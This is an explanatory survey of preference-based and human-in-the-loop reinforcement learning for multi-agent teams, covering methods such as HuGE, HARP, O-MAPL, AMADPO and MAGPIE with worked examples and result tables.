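### HuGE: using feedback to guide exploration

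Answers from a large crowd contain mistakes, and an agent that maximises a reward learned from them may learn the mistakes too. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, avoid this by using people's answers only to decide where a robot should explore. Their method, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), repeats four steps:

1. People see pictures of two situations that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. They can also answer "I don't know".
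2. A neural network learns from these answers to estimate how far each situation is from the goal.
3. The robot returns to a promising situation and tries random actions from there.
4. The policy learns from the recordings, without using people's answers. HuGE treats each recording as a successful example of reaching whatever situations the robot reached. If the robot was trying to open a microwave but opened a cupboard, it has still learned how to open the cupboard.

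HuGE chooses the situation *s* for the third step with probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha f(s')}}$$

where $f(s)$ is the estimated distance to the goal and α sets how much HuGE trusts the estimates. Suppose that three situations have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4. With α = 1, the robot returns to them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. If people have wrongly judged the third situation to be far away, the robot still goes there occasionally. Wrong answers therefore slow exploration down, but they don't change what counts as reaching the goal. In simulations with large amounts of added error, HuGE still learned the task, only more slowly.

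In the crowd experiment, 109 volunteers in 13 countries helped train a simulated robot arm to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. They gave 2,678 answers, about 25 each. Thirty answers took less than two minutes on average, so the volunteers spent under four hours in total. They were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and 43 had a graduate or professional degree, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

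The robot learned better from the crowd than from a program that answered using a simple handwritten reward, or from four people who gave 1,670 answers. Torne and colleagues conclude that a wider variety of people did no harm. But the crowd also gave about 1,000 more answers than the four did, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

Torne and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to move objects, using about 130 answers, and to draw the letter U, using 150. One person gave all the answers for each task, and the robot started from five demonstrations. An MIT News article, *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, attributes these results to crowdsourced feedback, but the paper describes the crowd experiment only in simulation.

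All of these results involve a single robot. HuGE also needs a goal that a picture can show. A picture of a delivered salad doesn't show how the cooks worked together, so this kind of feedback can't express a preference for smooth teamwork.

### When people are asked

Before training, people can supply demonstrations or general rules, but nobody has yet seen what the agents will get wrong. Feedback during training can address the agents' actual mistakes. In the human experiments in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the program saved pairs of clips, waited for a person to compare them, updated the reward model and resumed training. Five people took part, and each judged a shuffled mixture of clips from two algorithms without knowing which algorithm had produced each clip.

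Pauses for training can waste people's time. In a study by Muslimani and Taylor, people made 40 or 48 comparisons to train simple simulated machines, and each session took 1 to 1.5 hours. HuGE's volunteers answered 30 questions in two minutes because they didn't have to stay while the robot trained. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, HuGE skipped the questions and carried on.

Torne and colleagues found that asking questions more often reduced the amount of practice the robot needed but increased the number of answers people had to give. Frequent questions make sense when practice is slow, as it is on a physical robot, and fewer are enough in a fast simulation.

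People can also help after training. In *HARP* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), they help teams of 5 to 10 units in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. During training, the software learns to divide the units into groups and to estimate the value of each unit's actions and of each group. During a battle, it requests help when these values differ unusually widely within or between groups. A person then looks at a display of the units' positions and health, proposes new groups and chooses actions. A critic network scores the proposed groups against the current ones, so the person can see whether the new groups are better.

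With human help, the teams won every battle on all six maps. On a map where five marines face six, people helped at around 20% of time steps, and the win rate rose from 65.6% to 100%. On an easy map with eight marines on each side, people helped at only 2.61% of time steps, and the win rate rose from 96% to 100%.

The software had put all five marines on the harder map into a single group. People divided the work among them, for example by moving healthy marines forward and injured ones back. But people chose actions as well as groups, and Hu and colleagues did not test the two separately, so much of the improvement may have come from people simply playing well. Hu and colleagues present HARP as a method for non-experts, but they do not report how many people helped or how experienced they were. The help also does not change the agents' policies, so the agents would need it again in the next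 battle.

### Simulated teachers

Most experiments on learning from feedback rely heavily on simulated teachers. A basic simulated teacher adds up the task reward in each of two clips and always prefers the clip with the higher total. If the cooks chop a vegetable in one clip and nothing in the other, it picks the clip with the chopping, even if the cooks collided throughout it.

Cost is the main reason researchers often test preference learning without recruiting participants. They repeat each experiment many times with different random starting points, and every repetition would require new human answers. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those, at most nine studies, included non-experts.

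Of the 16 participants in their own study, 12 had a background in AI or machine learning and only three came from outside computer science. The method they tested starts by teaching the reward model that random behaviour is bad. It outperformed PEBBLE, a standard method for learning from comparisons, but the result mostly concerns people with technical training.

Some simulated teachers imitate human weaknesses. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes teachers that can choose at random between clips of similar quality, pick the wrong clip by accident at a fixed rate, or give more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount of 0.9 per step, for instance, the first step of a 25-step clip counts about 8% as much as the last.

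Real people differ from simulated teachers in several ways:

- **Efficiency.** Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons per task. On most tasks, human answers were between half as useful as simulated ones and equally useful. On a task with a four-legged robot they were much better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer an upright posture.
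- **Mistakes.** Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that people mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons. This mattered little in most of the video games they tested but did serious harm in one.
- **Timing.** Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared crowd workers with simulated teachers on three movement tasks. Agents did better with human feedback early in training and with simulated feedback late in training.
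- **Effect on rankings.** In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the competing methods did much worse with simulated teachers than with people, so the choice of teacher can affect which method looks best.

People may also disagree with the task reward itself. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) had five volunteers make 400 comparisons between clips to train a simulated robot arm to open a window. The screen showed each clip's return as a guide, but in one kind of comparison that the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return, because a high-return movement can look clumsy or indirect. A simulated teacher that follows the task reward would never make that choice. The paper doesn't report how often the volunteers did.

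In one of Muslimani and Taylor's two tasks, their method performed about equally well with people and with simulated teachers. Metcalf and colleagues consider simulated teachers good enough for developing methods and testing their parts. Simulated teachers are much less useful for finding out whether feedback can convey aims that nobody can write down, because they need a written reward.

### Watching several agents at once

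When a person watches three cooks and presses "bad", the signal could refer to any of them. TAMER's allowance for reaction time helps identify which moment the person meant, but not which cook. The person could have a separate button for each cook, but would then have to follow 600 actions in a 200-step episode. Many failures also involve two cooks at once, such as a collision or a missed handover. The number of possible pairs grows from three with three cooks to 45 with a *StarCraft* team of ten units.

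People can also easily misjudge what an agent could have done. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. A person who sees the whole kitchen may blame the blue cook for ignoring an onion that was outside the cook's view. The same study found that simple interventions can change such beliefs, so showing people what each cook observes might help.

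There is little evidence on how much harder the job becomes with more agents. In the experiments described here with TAMER, COACH and HuGE, and in those by Muslimani and Taylor and by Cao and colleagues, people judged a single agent. The HuGE team hopes to apply it to several agents, according to MIT News. HARP put people in charge of whole teams, but Hu and colleagues measured only how often the software requested help, not how long people took to answer, how much they overlooked or how tired they became.

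## Learning a reward from comparisons of whole-team behaviour

A person who compares two clips of the kitchen only picks the better one, but the agents need a numerical reward at every time step. Preference-based reward learning uses people's choices to train a reward model that supplies these rewards.

### From choices to rewards

Suppose a person watches two clips of equal length. In clip A, the red cook chops the onion and passes it across the counter. In clip B, the red and blue cooks block each other's way. The reward model assigns a reward $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ to each time step, and these rewards add up to a total for each clip, $R(A)$ and $R(B)$. The Bradley-Terry model converts the two totals into the probability that the person prefers A:

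$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

With totals of 1.2 and 0.4, the probability is 69%. It depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the comparisons collected so far:

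$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 if they found the clips equally good. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the totals is also more than twice as large for B, the unexpected answer. If ten people compare the same clips and eight choose A, the loss is lowest when the totals differ by ln(8/2), or about 1.39, so the size of the learned reward reflects how consistently people chose.

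Comparisons of equally long clips cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 1 to the reward at every time step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves every preference probability unchanged. In the kitchen, an episode ends when the team delivers the right salad, so if every time step earned a positive reward, the cooks could earn more by never delivering it.

### Where the method came from

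Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 to derive scores from paired comparisons. Elo chess ratings work on the same principle, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other. Several groups had used preferences in reinforcement learning before 2017, mostly on small problems. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks, video games and simulated robots.

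Their system ran three processes at once. The agent practised and learned from the current reward model, a program picked pairs of clips from this practice to show a person, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task and then compared clips lasting one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. They could also call two clips equal. If they said they could not compare a pair, the program discarded it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement with no obvious reward formula.

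Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to average zero because their zero point was arbitrary. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95% and limits how much one careless answer can distort the model. They kept asking people for comparisons throughout training, which improved results and prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

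Because new answers keep changing the reward, they chose learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. A team has to cope with changes in both the reward and its members' policies.

### One verdict for three cooks

The simplest extension to a team keeps the formula and adds up the rewards of all the agents:

$$R(A) = \sum_t \sum_i \hat r_i(o_{t,i}, a_{t,i})$$

where $o_{t,i}$ and $a_{t,i}$ are what agent *i* observes and does at time *t*. The person still gives one answer about the whole team.

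Suppose the red cook chops in clip A while the green cook stands in a corner. In clip B, red does nothing and green stands by the delivery square. The person chooses A. The reward model can fit this choice with the same loss by rewarding red for chopping, green for standing in the corner, or any mixture of the two. Separating these explanations requires further comparisons in which red chops while green is somewhere else. With more cooks, there are more such coincidences to rule out.

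A preference between two clips of a whole team can also be wrong about one of its members. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents do better overall in the first clip, but the third agent does better in the second. Training on the team-level answer then penalises the third agent's better behaviour. Asking about each agent separately would avoid this but require more answers.

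How much a clip shows about one agent also depends on its partners. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) applied the same formula and loss to a team of one person and one robot. A person cannot act alongside the robot for millions of training steps, so the software has to guess what the person would do. In the paper's simulations, another agent took the person's place, and the software substituted random actions once it had used up its allowance of that agent's real actions. The robot learned much less well without full access to its partner's policy. If the partner in a clip moves at random, the clip shows little about how the robot would work with a competent one.

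Bhambri and colleagues also had 20 lay users play a cooking game, but the users did not label clips for training. All of them succeeded when they followed a fixed plan, but they took longer over each action and reported more frustration when they had to adapt to the AI.

### Which behaviour the comparisons must include

A reward model can be badly wrong about joint behaviour that was missing from its training data. The risk is greatest in offline learning, where agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try new behaviour. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) worked out what the recordings must contain for an algorithm to find a Nash equilibrium.

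They use $U_D(\pi)$ to measure how uncertain the rewards and state changes under a set of policies π remain, given a dataset *D*. They then define three kinds of coverage, where π* denotes the equilibrium policies. The last column of the table counts the joint actions each kind requires at a single moment, for three cooks with five possible actions each and an equilibrium in which every cook has one fixed action.

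| Coverage | What must be small | What the recordings include | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-policy | $U_D(\pi^*)$ | The equilibrium | 1 |
| Unilateral | $\max_{i,\pi_i} U_D(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$ | The equilibrium and every change that one agent could make alone | 13 |
| Uniform | $\max_{\pi} U_D(\pi)$ | Everything the agents could do together | 125 |

For ten agents, the unilateral count rises only to 41, while the uniform count is almost 9.8 million.

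Earlier research had shown that single-policy coverage is enough for one agent. Zhang and colleagues use two small games to prove that it is not enough for several. In each game, two players each pick left or right, and the first wants the resulting number to be high while the second wants it to be low.

| First player | Second player | Result in game 1 | Result in game 2 | In the recordings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
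| Left | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Right | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Right | Left | 0 | 1 | No |

In game 1, left is the better choice for each player whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to pick left. In game 2, the equilibrium is for both to pick right. The recordings include both equilibria, but the two recorded outcomes are each worth 0.5 in both games. People comparing them would split evenly, so no number of answers could be enough to tell which game the players are in.

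An algorithm that sees the same data in both games has to produce the same policies for both. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities that the first and second players pick right under these policies. In game 1, the players could gain 0.5*p* and 0.5*q* by switching to left, a total of 0.5(*p* + *q*). In game 2, their possible gains from switching to right total 1 − 0.5(*p* + *q*). The two totals add up to 1, so in at least one game the players are 0.5 or more away from equilibrium.

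Adding recordings in which one player deviates would solve the problem. Suppose one shows the first player picking right while the second picks left, which is worth 0 to the first player in game 1 and 1 in game 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge who takes the first player's side would prefer the recording in which both pick left to this one about 62% of the time in game 1 and 38% in game 2. With enough answers, an algorithm could tell the games apart.

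Zhang and colleagues also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. Their algorithm looks for policies from which no agent could gain much by deviating, even when the data are interpreted pessimistically. The proof assumes that rewards and state changes are linear functions of known features, and the algorithm is too slow for practical use. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same setting with corrupted answers.

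The players in this counterexample are opponents. If agents share one reward, an algorithm can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions, so recordings of the best teamwork should in principle be enough. In practice, the recordings also need to include worse teamwork, because the reward model learns very little from comparing one excellent clip with another.

### Two remedies and a test with simulated teachers

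For practical use, Zhang and colleagues designed a simpler method with two additions to ordinary preference learning. One is a loss term that smooths the learned reward over time by penalising the squared difference between the rewards of neighbouring time steps, which favours spreading the reward out. Without this term, a model could fit the answers equally well with a sparse reward, placed entirely on the last time step, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only a clip's total reward.

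The other addition is a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. A second network learns to imitate the recordings and estimates the probability $\pi_b(s,a)$ that the recorded agents would take joint action *a* in state *s*. The new agents then learn from

$$\hat r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_b(s,a)$$

With β = 1, the penalty is 0.7 for a joint action that the recorded agents would take half the time, and 6.9 for one they would take once in a thousand times. This discourages agents from seeking high predicted rewards where the reward model has little data.

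The experiments used three tasks from the particle worlds and a two-cook version of *Overcooked*. A simulated teacher labelled the clips instead of people. It applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the clips' actual returns, so it sometimes preferred the clip with the lower return. Zhang and colleagues kept the amount of data constant and varied its source. In the table, "One weaker agent" means a team of experts in which one member had less training. Reference is a particle task in which each of two agents knows only the other's destination.

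| Source of the recordings | Score in *Overcooked* | Score in Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts experts, one weaker agent, all weaker agents, random play | 238.9 | −18.9 |
| Half experts, a quarter one weaker agent, a quarter random play | 221.8 | −18.8 |
| Three quarters experts, a quarter random play | 35.3 | −18.8 |
| Experts only | 3.4 | −29.0 |

Expert-only recordings produced the worst agents in both tasks. In Overcooked, replacing a quarter of the data with recordings of teams with one weaker agent raised the score from 35 to 222, although scores varied widely between runs. With a second learning algorithm, the score rose from 50 to 215. The replacement made almost no difference in Reference or in Spread, where agents cover landmarks. In Tag, where agents chase a faster opponent, the share of expert play mattered more than variety. The practical case for recording single-agent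 deviations therefore rests mainly on Overcooked, one of the four tasks.

In *Overcooked*, agents scored zero without the penalty, even with the most varied recordings, and 239 with β = 10. Smoothing improved scores in Spread and Reference but was unnecessary in *Overcooked*, where agents reached 240 without it.

Agents that continue to practise can avoid some of these problems, because new comparisons can cover whatever they have started doing. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method of this kind in which a language model supplies the labels. The method derives a team reward to train the central critic and individual rewards to train the policies. It did better than existing methods on a newer version of the StarCraft challenge and on multi-agent MuJoCo, in which different agents control the joints of a simulated robot.

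*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) applies comparison-based learning to teams of language-model agents. The team attempts each task twice, and an annotator compares the attempts by their returns under a known reward, so the comparisons do not reflect human opinion.

### Weighting moments and agents

Adding up rewards gives every moment and every agent the same weight. *Decoding Global Preferences* (Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the multi-agent preference transformer, a reward model that learns the weights. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, can interpret each part of its input in light of the others. The reward model uses a cascade of transformers to capture dependencies among moments and among agents.

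Kou and colleagues express this and simpler reward models in one formula for a clip's total:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t \, \mathrm{AGG}\{\rho(o_{t,1}, a_{t,1}), \ldots, \rho(o_{t,n}, a_{t,n})\}$$

The function ρ scores what each agent does, AGG combines the scores of the *n* agents, and $w_t$ is the weight given to moment *t*. In a simple reward model, AGG is an average and all moments have equal weight. The multi-agent preference transformer learns the weights and uses a transformer for AGG.

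If the only notable event in a clip of ten time steps is a handover with a combined score of 2, the handover adds 0.2 to the clip's total under equal weights of 0.1. With a learned weight of 0.6 for that moment, it adds 1.2. Learning how to combine agents helps score the handover itself. If the red cook cannot see the blue cook, a model that scores red separately has to give red's pass the same score whether blue is waiting for the onion or has walked away. A transformer can take both cooks into account.

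The model still has to infer all this from one answer per pair of clips, and the evidence on how well it does so is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that the model substantially improved performance in cooperative tasks and that the learned reward closely resembled one designed by experts. Kou and colleagues found that the model's predictions failed to match the true reward on a difficult *StarCraft* map.

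Kou and colleagues tested a transformer reward model on teams that mixed stronger and weaker agents, where a comparison of whole-team behaviour is especially misleading. Scripted teachers labelled 500 pairs for each of 24 datasets, and the reward models also received labels for individual agents. Agents that learned from the transformer outscored those that learned from a simple network on 16 datasets, matched them on two and scored lower on six. Agents trained with the same algorithm on the true task reward outscored those that learned from the transformer on 19 of the 24.

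Neither result comes from testing the transformer on human opinions of teamwork. A year after Zhu and colleagues published their model, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) reported in *O-MAPL* that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

### Learning without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then training agents on it allows errors to build up, since the agents may exploit mistakes that the model made earlier. Bui and colleagues combine the two stages in O-MAPL (Offline Multi-Agent Preference Learning). Their method learns the team's values directly from comparisons, using the fact that values imply rewards:

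$$r(s,a) = Q_{tot}(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_{tot}(s')\right]$$

$Q_{tot}(s,a)$ is the value of taking joint action *a* in state *s*, and $V_{tot}(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. If passing the onion has a value of 10 and the next state has a value of 9, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the implied reward for the pass is 10 − 0.99 × 9 = 1.09. O-MAPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the values to fit the recorded choices, without training a separate reward network.

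As in QMIX, another network combines the agents' individual values into a team value, but in O-MAPL this network only computes a weighted sum with non-negative weights. Bui and colleagues prove that the learning problem then has no inferior solutions in which training could get stuck. The proof assumes that training adjusts the values and weights directly, and the guarantee no longer holds if the combining network has two layers.

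Each agent's policy then learns by imitating the recordings, with more weight on moments that went well for the team:

$$\text{weight} = e^{(Q_{tot}(s,a) - V_{tot}(s))/\beta}$$

In this formula, β controls how strongly the weights favour better actions. With β = 1, a joint action that is 1 better than the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 1 worse gets 0.37. All agents get the same weight at each moment, so if red chops while green stands idle, green imitates the idling as strongly as red imitates the chopping. Credit becomes more accurate over many recordings if agents also idle at moments when the team does badly.

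### How O-MAPL compared with other methods

Bui and colleagues tested O-MAPL on 19 *StarCraft* maps, with 2,000 pairs of clips per map and two sources of labels. One was a rule that preferred the clip from the better set of recordings, for example "expert" over "medium". The other was the language model GPT-4o, which received a description of each clip's game states, including the units' health and positions. The table shows win rates averaged over all 19 maps.

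| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent learns separately from the comparisons | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward model first, then policies | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Imitation of the preferred clips | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Values without a reward model, equal weights for agents | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

The two-stage method did no better on average than imitating the preferred clips. With rule-based labels, it won only 49% of battles on the corridor map, compared with 89% for imitation. Dropping the reward model seems to account for most of O-MAPL's advantage, because the version that weights agents equally performs nearly as well.

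With rule-based labels, O-MAPL had the highest win rate on 16 maps and tied for the highest on one. Many of its leads were small compared with the variation in the results, which was often around 20 percentage points either way, so its consistency across maps is better evidence of an advantage than any single lead. Win rates were still low on difficult maps. For example, when six units faced eight stronger ones, O-MAPL won 4.5% of battles and the two-stage method won 1.6%.

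GPT-4o's labels led to better results than the rule's on 18 of the 19 maps. A likely reason is that the rule ranks a clip by the set it came from, so it can rank a poor stretch of play by an expert team above a good stretch by a weaker one.

For multi-agent MuJoCo, Bui and colleagues used 1,000 pairs per task and only rule-based labels, because they could not extract the details that GPT-4o needed from the robots' states. O-MAPL scored highest on all three tasks:

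| Simulated robot | Imitation | Two-stage method | Equal weights for agents | O-MAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 808 | 890 | 847 | 1,114 |
| Ant | 1,304 | 1,334 | 1,376 | 1,406 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,120 | 4,234 | 4,288 | 4,382 |

Only the lead on Hopper was large compared with the variation between results.

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that O-MAPL still needs many comparisons, which matters most when people have to supply them. The contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 2,000 comparisons would take about two to three hours. But they watched a single agent for no more than two seconds at a time, and judging a *StarCraft* team of 20 units would probably take longer.

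## Feedback about individual agents

A person comparing two clips of a 20-unit *StarCraft* team has many units to watch, and their answer still applies to all 20 at once. Mu and colleagues give the example of online battle games, in which attackers, defenders and supporters have different jobs. Judging only the defender is simpler than judging the whole team, which requires weighing good defending against poor attacking. Mu and colleagues expect judging agents individually to reduce mental effort, but they did not test this on people.

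Separate judgements also make it clearer which agent deserves credit. If a person says that red did well and green did badly, the reward model doesn't have to infer this from a verdict on the whole team.

The drawback is that evaluators have to give more answers. The table shows how many judgements two clips of 25 time steps require.

| What evaluators judge | Three agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
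| Which clip is better for the whole team | 1 | 1 |
| Which clip is better for each agent | 3 | 10 |
| Whether each agent did well or badly in each clip | 6 | 20 |
| Which agent did better, for every pair of agents at every time step | 150 | 2,250 |

Research on these options is recent. Mattson (2026) notes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have not yet fully extended demonstrations, corrections and preferences to teams.

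### Comparing agents within one episode

*DPM*, by Kang, Lee and Yun, combines comparisons of whole clips with comparisons of individual agents' contributions, all made by a language model. According to Kou and colleagues, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every time step, so 50 rankings of three agents produce 150 judgements. They consider this very demanding for people and language models alike. The method also needs a detailed written description of each environment. In *StarCraft* tests with sparse rewards, DPM significantly outperformed the methods Kang and colleagues compared it with.

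In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) require only one label, good or poor, per agent per episode. They simulated five uncrewed boats defending an island against five attacking boats. The attackers are faster than the defenders, at 35 knots to 25, but they head straight for the island without dodging. At each step, a defender turns slightly left, turns slightly right or keeps its course.

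Suppose an evaluator labels three defending boats good and two poor. The software turns these labels into 3 × 2 = 6 comparisons, each between a good boat and a poor one. It then trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, using the rewards of two boats in place of the total rewards of two clips. The reward model takes as input each boat's path and the paths of the others, and gives each boat one reward at the end of the episode.

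If all five boats do well, or all five do badly, the episode produces no comparisons. Comparisons within an episode also can't show whether it went better than another episode, because adding the same amount to all five boats' rewards leaves the comparisons unchanged. DPM gets this information from its comparisons of whole clips, and Kim and colleagues get it by keeping the original task reward.

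Kim and colleagues tested three rules, which required boats to stay inside a circle, avoid crossing each other's paths dangerously, and each take on a different attacker. The first two columns of figures show how accurately the reward model predicted preferences under each rule. The last two show the effect of training the boats further with agent-level feedback.

| Rule | Accuracy with team-level labels | Accuracy with agent-level labels | Preference satisfaction, before and after | Successful defences, before and after |
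|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 99.9% | 99.9% | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Crossing | 80.6% | 99.3% | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| Assignment | 84.0% | 94.7% | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

Agent-level labels made no difference to the circle rule, which concerns one boat at a time, but helped considerably with the two rules that involve several boats. Even so, a nearly perfect reward model for crossings raised preference satisfaction by only about six percentage points. The study can't show whether agent-level labels lead to better policies than team-level ones, because Kim and colleagues did not use team-level labels in the further training.

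During this training, the boats maximised the task reward plus λ times the learned reward. With λ up to 5, the success rate stayed fairly stable while preference satisfaction improved. With λ at 25 or above, the success rate fell to 0% for the circle and assignment rules, the two whose results Kim and colleagues plotted. The boats continued to improve at staying inside the circle, which they can do without intercepting anyone, but their performance on the assignment rule first rose and then fell. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to how each rule relates to the task. The learned reward's correlation with the task reward was −0.22 for the circle rule and +0.20 for the assignment rule.

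Kim and colleagues used a script written by ChatGPT, instead of people, to label the boats. The script applied fixed criteria to the episode logs and later measured preference satisfaction. The experiment only shows that a reward model can recover rules that are already written down, although they wanted to capture experts' intuitions that are hard to put into a formula.

### Comparing an agent with itself

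The five boats are identical and have the same job, so it makes sense to ask which did better. Mu and colleagues object that such comparisons can be meaningless or misleading when agents have different roles. If the red cook chops for 20 time steps while the blue cook waits by the delivery square for a plate, red has been busier, but blue may be where the team needs it.

Kou and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each agent with itself in another clip. Their method, AMADPO, trains a network to predict preferences and uses it to score each agent. AMADPO then makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the other clip less likely, weighting some agents more than others. If three cooks in the preferred clip have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the policies learn mostly from the highest-scoring cook.

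AMADPO reverses the weights in the rejected clip, so the policies mostly move away from the worst cook's behaviour. Without the reversal, a good cook on a bad team would have the most influence on what the agents learn to avoid. When Kou and colleagues dropped the reversal on two *StarCraft* maps, the average return fell each time. On the map where eight marines face nine, it fell from 11.3 to 7.9 with the better of two datasets.

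On 19 of 24 datasets, AMADPO achieved higher average returns than an established algorithm that learned from the true task reward, although some of the leads were tiny. Its labels may have given it an advantage. A script labelled each unit according to the quality of the policy controlling it, information the task reward doesn't contain. A person watching the clips would have to infer that quality from the unit's behaviour.

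### One evaluator for each agent

Mu and colleagues go further and give each agent its own evaluator, which they call a teacher. Their method, MAGPIE (Multi-Agent Preference-Integrated Learning), repeats five steps:

1. The agents act, and the software stores what happened.
2. At regular intervals, each teacher compares 300 pairs of short clips and judges only its own agent's contribution.
3. Each agent's reward model learns from its teacher's answers, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
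4. The software adds up the outputs of all the reward models and recalculates the rewards for the stored experience.
5. QMIX trains the agents' policies to maximise this total.

At the pace of the contractors in 2017, each round would take a human teacher 15 to 25 minutes.

Because of the fourth step, the agents share one reward, even though their teachers judged them separately. QMIX must still assign credit to each agent, so MAGPIE simplifies the judging more than the credit assignment.

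Adding up the rewards can also give decisive teachers more influence than hesitant ones, because consistent answers lead to larger learned rewards.

Mu and colleagues first analyse an idealised procedure that tries a new policy for one agent, keeps it if that agent's teacher prefers the result, and continues until no teacher prefers any further change. If teachers prefer a change exactly when it raises the team's true return, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium.

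Real reward models contain errors, so Mu and colleagues also calculate how far from equilibrium the agents could be:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2n\,\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *n* is the number of agents, $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in any one agent's reward at a time step, and ε is the most that an agent could gain by changing only its own policy. The errors of the *n* reward models can add up at every time step, and the discounted sum over an infinite episode multiplies their total by 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the errors make the current policy look better than it is and the alternative look worse.

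With three agents, an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, ε is 2 × 3 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 6. If each reward model's output lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 300, so an agent could gain at most 2% of that. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving ε to 3 requires about four times as many. The bound applies to gains measured by the teachers' combined standards, which may differ from the task reward.

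### When one fast stage floods the next

The proof fails if a change that looks better for one agent harms the team. Mu and colleagues' production line shows how this could happen. Three agents each control one stage of making mobile phones: mounting parts on circuit boards, assembly and testing. Each agent chooses between three speeds. The team receives a reward of 0.5 for each finished phone and loses 1 for each item that overflows a stage's storage. It also loses reward for using energy.

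Suppose the storage space at assembly is full and assembly can handle four boards per time step. The table uses made-up numbers and leaves out energy. The first stage's teacher gives 0.5 for each board that leaves the stage, and assembly's teacher gives 0.5 for each board that assembly handles.

| | First stage at medium speed | First stage at high speed |
|---|---|---|
| Boards leaving the first stage | 4 | 6 |
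| Phones finished | 4 | 4 |
| Boards overflowing at assembly | 0 | 2 |
| **Team reward** | **2** | **0** |
| First stage's score | 2 | 3 |
| Assembly's score if its teacher ignores overflow | 2 | 2 |
| Assembly's score if its teacher subtracts 1 per overflowing board | 2 | 0 |

The first stage's teacher prefers high speed, although high speed wipes out the team's reward. Adding up the teachers' scores can still prevent the mistake. If assembly's teacher takes overflow into account, the total is 4 at medium speed and 3 at high speed, so the agents learn to use medium speed. If that teacher ignores overflow, the total at high speed rises to 5, and the agents learn to flood assembly.

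As a safeguard, MAGPIE adds a penalty during reward-model training whenever a teacher prefers a clip with a lower total. But the penalty can't correct a short-sighted teacher, because it changes the reward model, not the teacher's answers. In the example where assembly's teacher counts overflow, the penalty would push the total towards favoring high speed, to match the preference of the first stage's teacher.

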